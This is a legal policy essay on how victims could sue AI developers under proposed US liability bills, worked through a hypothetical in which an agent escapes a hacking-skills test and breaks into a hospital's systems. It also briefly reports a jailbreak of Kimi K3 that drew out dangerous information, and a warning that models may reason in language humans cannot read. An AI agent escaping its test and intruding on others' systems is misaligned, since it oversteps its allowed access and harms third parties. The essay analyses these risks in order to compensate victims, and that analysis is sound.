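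A victim's suit against a company would get less help from the conviction of one engineer than from the conviction of the company itself, because the company was not a party to the engineer's trial and could contest the facts. A company may also avoid conviction through a deal in which prosecutors postpone the charges and later drop them. Such deals usually include an agreed statement of facts that the company promises not to contradict, so victims have reason to read them closely.

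A victim can still sue and win after an acquittal, because the victim was not a party to the criminal case and the jury may only have had a reasonable doubt. A criminal jury acquitted O. J. Simpson of two murders in 1995, and in 1997 a civil jury held him liable for the deaths.

### Should a declination open the courthouse?

A legislature could go further than any of the four designs and let victims sue only after prosecutors had declined the case. Supporters could reasonably argue that this rule would keep civil lawyers out of ongoing investigations, spare the defendant from fighting two cases at once, and reserve the courts' time for people whom the criminal law had failed.

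Prosecutors often don't make a clear decision about whether to bring charges, and they may not tell the victim when they do. In 2007 federal prosecutors in Florida secretly agreed not to charge Jeffrey Epstein and left his victims believing that the investigation was still open. In 2021 the Eleventh Circuit held that the victims could not sue to enforce their statutory right to confer with prosecutors, because the prosecutors had not filed charges. If a victim could sue only after prosecutors decided not to charge, Epstein's victims would have had no way of knowing that they could sue.

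The delay could also bar a victim's claim. The clinic would have had to wait until 1 March 2029 to sue, and a two-year deadline like the hacking law's would have expired that same day. Congress could pause the deadline during an investigation, but the clinic would still have gone two years without its $400,000, and witnesses would have forgotten more.

Oddly, the rule would keep victims from using the new right in the strongest cases. If prosecutors charged the developer and won, the clinic could not sue under it, because prosecutors would not have declined the case. The clinic might get restitution for its repair bills, but a patient injured because her records had disappeared could not get damages for pain through restitution. A legislature worried about paying victims twice does not need to block their suits, because federal law already subtracts civil damages from restitution for the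 same loss.

A declination trigger would also make the government's refusal central to every case, because each victim would have to begin by telling the court that prosecutors had turned her down in order to show that she was entitled to sue. Defendants already present such decisions as vindication, as the football players' lawyers did in Brzonkala's case, although the usual reasons for declining a case do not settle a civil claim. For this reason, federal appeals courts have held that a property owner suing his insurer over a suspicious fire should not tell the jury that nobody prosecuted him for arson.

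A related weakness of notice-and-bar is that a diligent government case blocks the victim's suit even if the government seeks no compensation for the victim. California's suit over the Hugging Face intrusion seeks penalties and court orders, and such a rule might have stopped Hugging Face from suing for its own repair costs.

An independent right is therefore the better choice, provided that it protects criminal investigations. The legislature could write:

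> (1) An injured person may sue whether or not officials have investigated the incident or brought, declined or finished a case over it. (2) The plaintiff must send the complaint to the attorney general within 14 days of filing it. (3) If the attorney general shows that particular requests for evidence would interfere with a criminal case, the judge may halt those requests for up to 60 days, and may renew the halt if the attorney general shows this again. The defendant must preserve the AI system and its records. (4) A defendant convicted over the incident may not deny the elements of the offence. Neither side may use a decision not to prosecute as evidence.

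The notice in the second part is only for information. It would let prosecutors learn about incidents that a developer had not reported, and the victim would not have to wait for their reply.

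## Would the proposed laws let victims win and collect?

At the Senate hearing on AI agents in September 2026, Josh Hawley imagined a recklessly built agent crashing a hospital's emergency room. Roll Call reported him saying that in that case "it's the people who made it who should be responsible." Several legislators, including Hawley, have proposed ways to make developers pay, but some of the proposals would do little for a hospital in that situation.

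Suppose a developer is testing an agent's hacking skills. The agent escapes from the test and breaks into the computers of a private hospital that has never dealt with the developer. The hospital spends $500,000 on restoring servers and records and $300,000 on extra staff, and it loses $1.2 million in income from cancelled operations, for a total of $2 million. No patient is physically hurt.

Under existing law, the hospital would be in roughly the same position as Hugging Face. It would have to prove intent under the federal hacking law or sue for negligence, and the negligence suit could fail because most of the $2 million loss is purely financial.

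### What each proposal would do for the hospital

Hawley and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) on 29 September 2025. It treats AI systems as products and makes a developer liable if a victim proves any of the following:

- The developer took too little care over the system's design.
- It took too little care over instructions or warnings.
- The system did not live up to an explicit promise.
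- The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when the developer sold or distributed it. This is strict liability.

The bill defines "design" to include testing, so the first claim seems to fit the hospital's case. But a plaintiff who alleges a defective design must also prove that a reasonable alternative was available "at the time of sale or distribution," and the developer has neither sold nor distributed an agent that it is still testing. The strict liability claim has the same problem. A sympathetic judge might rely on an exception for "manifestly unreasonable" designs, which does not require the plaintiff to prove an alternative. The developer would still have a good argument that the bill does not cover tests.

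A failure-to-warn claim would depend on what the developer knew when the system "left the developer's control." That phrase fits an escape, but warnings are meant for users, and the hospital did not use the system.

The hospital might not be able to sue under the bill at all. The bill lets the US attorney general, a state attorney general, "an individual" or "a class of individuals" sue. In 2012 the Supreme Court held that "individual" in a law on torture meant a human being, because that is the word's ordinary meaning. Under that reading, a company that owns a hospital would not qualify. But the bill also promises liability for "harm to business or consumer" and defines a "claimant" to include companies, so the wording may be a drafting mistake. However, the sponsors' own summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development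 (AI LEAD) Act*, repeats the same list of plaintiffs. Replacing "an individual" with "a claimant" would let companies sue.

The liability part of Senator Blackburn's March 2026 draft follows the AI LEAD Act closely. According to Barnes & Thornburg, developers would face claims for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty, and the harms covered include property damage and financial loss. The hospital's losses fit that description. If the draft also copies the AI LEAD Act's list of plaintiffs and its references to sale, the hospital's claim would fail for the same reasons.

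Hawley has since proposed a narrower bill with Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the federal hacking law (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*). A developer would face criminal and civil liability if it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack and it failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss.

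This would suit the hospital much better. A company that is testing an agent's hacking skills would find it hard to deny knowing that the agent may have them. The hospital would have to prove only that the precautions were inadequate, not that anyone intended the break-in. The existing hacking law counts income lost when service is interrupted, so income lost from the cancelled operations should qualify.

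Victims' chances depend heavily on the bill's final wording. Roll Call described the standard for developers as "reckless design," which is harder to prove than carelessness because recklessness usually means ignoring a known danger. The hacking law's bar on negligent-design suits could also defeat the new claim unless the bill overrides it.

Representative Trahan's CLAIM Act, released as a draft on 7 October 2026, would be simpler for a victim. It would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). The draft is meant to help third parties sue (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*), specifically for damages (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*), so the bill Trahan plans for the next Congress is likely to include a private right of action.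 The hospital would have to prove only that the developer's agent broke in and what the break-in cost.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), or ARCH Act, is a model bill for state legislatures. It would declare the development of the most advanced models an abnormally dangerous activity, a category courts have long applied to blasting with explosives. Companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, a measure of total computation, would be strictly liable and could not argue that the model had acted autonomously. Liability does not depend on a sale, so the Act would cover tests.

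But the ARCH Act applies only to catastrophes: at least 100 deaths, at least 500 people with substantial injuries or illness, more than $1 billion in property damage, or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Even if all the losses counted as property damage, it would take more than 500 break-ins like this one within twelve months to pass $1 billion. The hospital would have to rely on the infrastructure clause, which covers assets whose disruption would have a "debilitating impact" on a state's public health or safety. The only trauma centre in a thinly populated state might qualify, but one of several hospitals in a large city probably would not. A companion model bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), would treat advanced models as products and might cover smaller losses.

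| Proposal | Status | Whom a victim could sue | What the victim must prove about fault | Would the hospital recover? |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| AI LEAD Act | Sent to a Senate committee, September 2025 | Developers; some deployers | Lack of care, a broken promise or a defect | Probably not, as written |
| Blackburn draft | Discussion draft, March 2026 | Developers; some deployers | Much the same | Doubtful if it copies the AI LEAD Act's limits |
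| Hawley–Murphy bill | Announced September 2026 | Developers and operators of agents that hack | For a developer, inadequate precautions and reason to know that the agent could hack | Probably |
| CLAIM Act | Draft, October 2026 | Developers | Nothing | Very probably |
| ARCH Act | Model state bill, July 2026 | Developers of the most advanced models | Nothing | Only as critical infrastructure |

None of these proposals is close to becoming law. On 3 August 2026, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed only the TAKE IT DOWN Act as enacted among the federal AI bills it follows. On 1 October, Roll Call called the Hawley–Murphy bill "upcoming", while Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, wrote that the senators had introduced it. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse. Durbin also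 retires then, so the AI LEAD Act will need a new Democratic sponsor.

### Evidence inside the lab

Even under strict liability, the hospital has to prove that a particular company's agent caused its losses. The hospital's logs might show only a series of connections from rented cloud servers. 葉 reports that Senator Ruben Gallego raised this problem at the September hearing, where he pointed out that reporting rogue models is not mandatory.

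If the hospital also has to prove fault, it needs test records that show who built the environment, whether an agent had escaped before, and what the staff did about it. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that secrecy about testing at many AI labs makes it hard to establish liability after something goes wrong. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) makes the same point: "Victims can't prove what they can't see." A plaintiff can demand internal records, but usually only after persuading a judge that her complaint already contains enough facts to proceed.

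The CLAIM Act and the ARCH Act reduce the problem by making it irrelevant whether the developer took care. The AI LEAD Act, more modestly, lets a jury infer that a product was defective, without proof of a specific defect, if the incident was of a kind that ordinarily results from one. An agent that broke out of a test and into a hospital's systems would probably fit that description, but this rule, too, refers to defects at the time of sale or distribution. Blackburn's draft would help indirectly by fining advanced developers at least $1 million a day for failing to take part in federal evaluations. Those evaluations would give the government some evidence.

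The developer might also delete its records before the hospital knows whom to sue. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, recommended at the hearing that developers preserve their agents' "chain of thought," the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Neither the AI LEAD Act nor the ARCH Act requires this. Victims would have four years to sue under the first and six under the second, starting when they discovered or should have discovered the injury, so it would make sense to require developers to keep records for at least that long. This requirement should start soon, because Hobbhahn also warned that within a year models might develop language that humans cannot understand. A jury could learn little from records in such a language without an expert to interpret them.

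### The cost of suing

Suppose the hospital hires three experts who each work 300 hours at $600 an hour, for a total of $540,000. Its lawyer takes a third of the award, or about $667,000 if the hospital wins the full $2 million. The hospital would then keep about $793,000, less than 40% of what it lost. A clinic with a $400,000 loss would spend more on the same experts than it could win.

Under the AI LEAD Act, a winning plaintiff could recover "reasonable attorney fees and other litigation costs." That would help considerably with the lawyer's bill but might not cover experts' fees, because the Supreme Court has repeatedly refused to read general words about costs as including them. Without clearer wording, a federal court can normally award only $40 for each day a witness attends. Congress should expressly include experts' fees. The ARCH Act does not provide for a private plaintiff's legal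 fees, although strict liability would leave fewer questions for experts to argue about.

The hospital at least lost enough to justify a lawsuit. Suppose the agent also copied the records of 60,000 patients, and each lost $50 in time and credit checks. Together they lost $3 million, more than the hospital did, but no patient would hire a lawyer to recover $50.

The usual answer is a class action, in which a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Both the AI LEAD Act and the ARCH Act allow them, but the patients would meet the ARCH Act's threshold no more easily than the hospital. Under the AI LEAD Act, being individuals would give the patients one advantage over the hospital. In federal court, each patient would still need a concrete injury, and prying into medical records probably counts as one.

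Arbitration clauses can block class actions by sending each customer's dispute to a private arbitrator. The hospital's patients never agreed to let the developer's agent into their records, but many of them probably have accounts with the developer. In 2024 Disney argued that a man whose wife had died after a meal at a Disney World restaurant had to go to arbitration because he had signed up for a trial of its streaming service. Disney dropped the argument after a public outcry. An AI company with hundreds of millions of users could make the same argument against many bystanders.

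The AI LEAD Act would void terms that waive rights or rule out a court or procedure, and Blackburn's draft would void terms that waive rights or unreasonably limit liability. The ARCH Act expressly overrides arbitration clauses, but a state probably cannot do that, so victims would need Congress to do it. The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 generally requires courts to enforce such clauses, and in 2012 the Supreme Court overturned a West Virginia ruling that had exempted injury and death claims against nursing homes from arbitration.

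### When companies blame each other

So far, the developer has also deployed the agent. Suppose instead that a delivery company had bought the agent and was using it when it broke into the hospital. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that the law has not settled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for their instructions.

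Under the AI LEAD Act, the delivery company would be liable as if it were the developer only if it had substantially modified the agent or intentionally misused it. Otherwise, a judge would have to dismiss the company if the developer was in court and able to pay. This would save the hospital from paying for a long fight between two companies. But it would also protect a delivery company that carelessly gave the agent its administrators' passwords, because that is neither a modification nor intentional misuse. The hospital would have to sue the company for that carelessness under state law.

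If both companies were at fault, each would be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct." The phrase seems to contradict itself, because joint and several liability normally lets a victim collect the whole award from either defendant, while liability for a portion does not. If a jury put 70% of the blame on the developer and 30% on a delivery company that had gone bankrupt, the hospital could collect the full $2 million from the developer under joint and several liability, but only $1.4 million if the developer owed just its portion.

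The ARCH Act is clearer. Every large developer that contributed to the model would owe the full amount and could then recover a share from the others. Deployers, cloud providers and ordinary users would be exempt from the Act but not from other laws. The Act would also void contracts in which a deployer promises to cover the developer's liability. The Future of Life Institute says developers use these contracts to push the risk onto smaller companies.

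Open-weight models are a harder case, because anyone can download one, remove its safeguards and run it privately. 葉 reports that the British security company Mindgard got Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to produce dangerous information about cyberattacks, assassinations and biological weapons. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, arguing that they strengthen defences and transparency. If an untraceable criminal used such a model against the hospital, the developer might be the only possible defendant.

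The AI LEAD Act has no special rule for open weights. Its strict liability claim excludes harm caused solely by a deployer's substantial modification, but only if the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated the change. Every developer that publishes weights can anticipate that somebody will remove the safeguards, so this defence should often fail.

Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, a developer that published its weights would be strictly liable for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophes within five years of release. This may be more lenient than the rule for a developer that kept its weights private, which would be liable for every catastrophe its model caused, foreseeable or not, with no five-year limit. If courts read the clause that way, a developer could reduce its liability by publishing its weights, which the drafters presumably did not want.

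The AI LEAD Act would require foreign developers to appoint someone in the United States to receive legal papers. This would make it easier to start a lawsuit against them but would not bring any of their assets into the country. If the developer could not be made to answer the suit, the victim could hold the deployer liable instead, which would help if the deployer were a bank but not if it were the criminal.

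### Whether there is any money

OpenAI could easily pay a $2 million judgment. A start-up or the delivery company might depend on its insurer. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them optional exclusions for injury and damage arising from generative AI. A company whose policy contains such an exclusion may have to pay for the hospital's losses itself, which could bankrupt it.

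Insurers also commonly refuse to pay for deliberate harm, and California law bars them from covering wilful acts. A plaintiff who proves very bad conduct may therefore be unable to collect from the insurer. This is especially likely for claims under the Hawley–Murphy bill, because the same facts could amount to a crime. Murphy has said that executives could go to prison if their products cause damage. That threat might prevent some break-ins, but it would not compensate the victims of those that still happen. Strict liability largely avoids the insurance problem, since the victim does not have to accuse anyone of misconduct.

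Neither the AI LEAD Act nor the ARCH Act requires developers to carry insurance. The hospital might have its own cyberattack insurance. Its insurer would then pay first and could sue the developer to recover the money. Many small clinics would have no such insurance.

Some losses could exceed the value of the company that caused them. Suppose a start-up worth $2 billion causes $10 billion in damage. Even if the victims seized everything it had, they would recover only 20 cents for each dollar they lost. The ARCH Act would also let them sue the developer of the model the start-up built on, as well as a parent company that had managed the work. The AI LEAD Act would let them sue the deployer if the developer was insolvent, which could be harsh on a small business that had used the product as intended.

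Kierans and colleagues draw partly on the liability rules for nuclear power, which better ensure that victims are paid. American operators of large reactors must buy $500 million of insurance for each site and contribute to a shared pool if an accident costs more. The ARCH Act is meant for disasters on that scale but has no such pool, so victims could win judgments that nobody could pay.

### The fear of too many lawsuits

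Critics worry more that lawyers will profit from these suits than that victims will fail to collect. In *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, a paper for the Progressive Policy Institute, a centre-left think tank, Goldberg and Hansen oppose letting private lawyers enforce AI regulations for profit. They prefer enforcement by attorneys general, who usually investigate before they sue and can let a company correct an honest mistake. California's attorney general said in 2021 that 75% of the companies his office had warned under the state's privacy law then complied. Goldberg is also a partner at Shook, Hardy & Bacon, a law firm that defends companies in such suits, but the paper's evidence still deserves a response.

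Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get written consent before they collect fingerprints or face scans. A person can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. In January 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court let a mother sue because a Six Flags amusement park had taken her son's thumbprint for a season pass. She did not have to show any harm beyond the violation. Illinois had 9 cases under the law in the year before that ruling, 134 in the year after it, and more than 200 in the year after that.

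In 2023 the same court held, by four votes to three, that every scan was a separate violation. White Castle, a fast-food chain, had scanned its workers' fingerprints whenever they used certain company systems. It estimated that it could owe the class of 9,500 employees $17 billion, which is about 1,800 scans each at $1,000 a scan. That sum bore no relation to any harm the scans did. White Castle later settled for about $9.4 million.

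Goldberg and Hansen also cite a finding from Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, that the average plaintiff in these class actions received $506, while the lawyers received $11.5 million. This is misleading because it compares one person's payment with the lawyers' fee for representing the whole class. If the lawyers took a third of a settlement, a fee of $11.5 million would leave $23 million for the class, enough to pay about 45,000 people $506 each.

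The lawsuits also changed what companies did. In 2022 the face-recognition company Clearview AI settled a case brought by the American Civil Liberties Union and agreed to stop selling access to its database to most private businesses, in Illinois and elsewhere. Facebook paid $650 million over software that recognised faces in users' photographs. It shut the system down in 2021, though it had other reasons besides the lawsuit, including pressure from regulators.

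In August 2024 Illinois limited each person to one recovery for repeated scans by the same company using the same method. People can still sue without proving harm. Under the new limit, White Castle's 9,500 employees could have claimed at most $9.5 million for negligent violations, or $47.5 million for reckless ones. Judges at first disagreed about whether the limit applied to cases already under way.

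The AI LEAD Act and the ARCH Act are much less likely to cause this problem, because neither offers private plaintiffs a fixed sum for each violation and both require actual harm. The hospital could claim $2 million because it lost that much. Goldberg and Hansen accept private suits by injured people, so they should not object to the hospital suing, although they think existing law already gives it enough ways to sue.

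Their warning applies better to the AI LEAD Act's definition of harm, which includes "distortion of a person's behavior that would be highly offensive to a reasonable person." A lawyer could try to use those words to bring a class action for everyone who had grown too attached to a chatbot. Goldberg and Hansen also point out that a class settlement can extinguish the claim of someone with much worse injuries than the rest. Class members can usually opt out of a settlement for damages, but only if they notice it in time. Congress could reduce both risks by limiting class actions to financial losses and breaches of privacy, and leaving physical and psychological injuries to individual suits.

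### Is existing law enough?

The White House also wants AI companies to face lawsuits, but under existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate," Stanciuc reports. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, agrees that existing liability law would work better than new rules. Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm partly supported them at the Senate hearing, praising the common law as "flexible and adaptable enough" for new situations. But he also urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable.

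Gabriel Weil, who proposed punitive damages for near misses, replied that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law." That goes a little too far, because a victim can sue for negligence. But the hospital could lose such a case because its losses were mostly financial, because it could not find out what had gone wrong in the test, or because reasonable care would not have prevented the harm.

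Taken literally, Bessent's statement describes strict liability, which would make creators liable for what they build even if they built it carefully. Existing law does not impose strict liability when an agent escapes from a test, but the CLAIM Act apparently would.

The choice between negligence and strict liability affects which tests a developer runs as well as who pays afterwards. Suppose each test has a 1% chance of an escape that costs outsiders $2 million, even when the developer takes every reasonable precaution. The expected cost to outsiders is $20,000 a test. Under a negligence rule, a careful developer pays none of it, so it has no financial reason to skip a test worth only $5,000 to the company. Under strict liability, it pays the $20,000 on average and runs only tests worth more than that.

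The main drawback of strict liability is that developers would skip some useful tests. Companies test models' hacking skills partly to find dangers before release. The public benefits from the results, but the developer would bear the whole cost of an escape. That is a better reason to subsidise the most valuable tests, or to run them in government facilities, than to make a hospital pay for the damage from an escape.

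Congress could combine the scope of the Hawley–Murphy bill with the standard in the CLAIM Act, and make developers strictly liable when their agents break into other people's computers. Such a law would raise few free speech problems. It should let both companies and individuals sue, apply to tests as well as sales, and require developers to keep their agents' logs. The hospital could then recover its $2 million without proving what anyone at the developer knew or intended.
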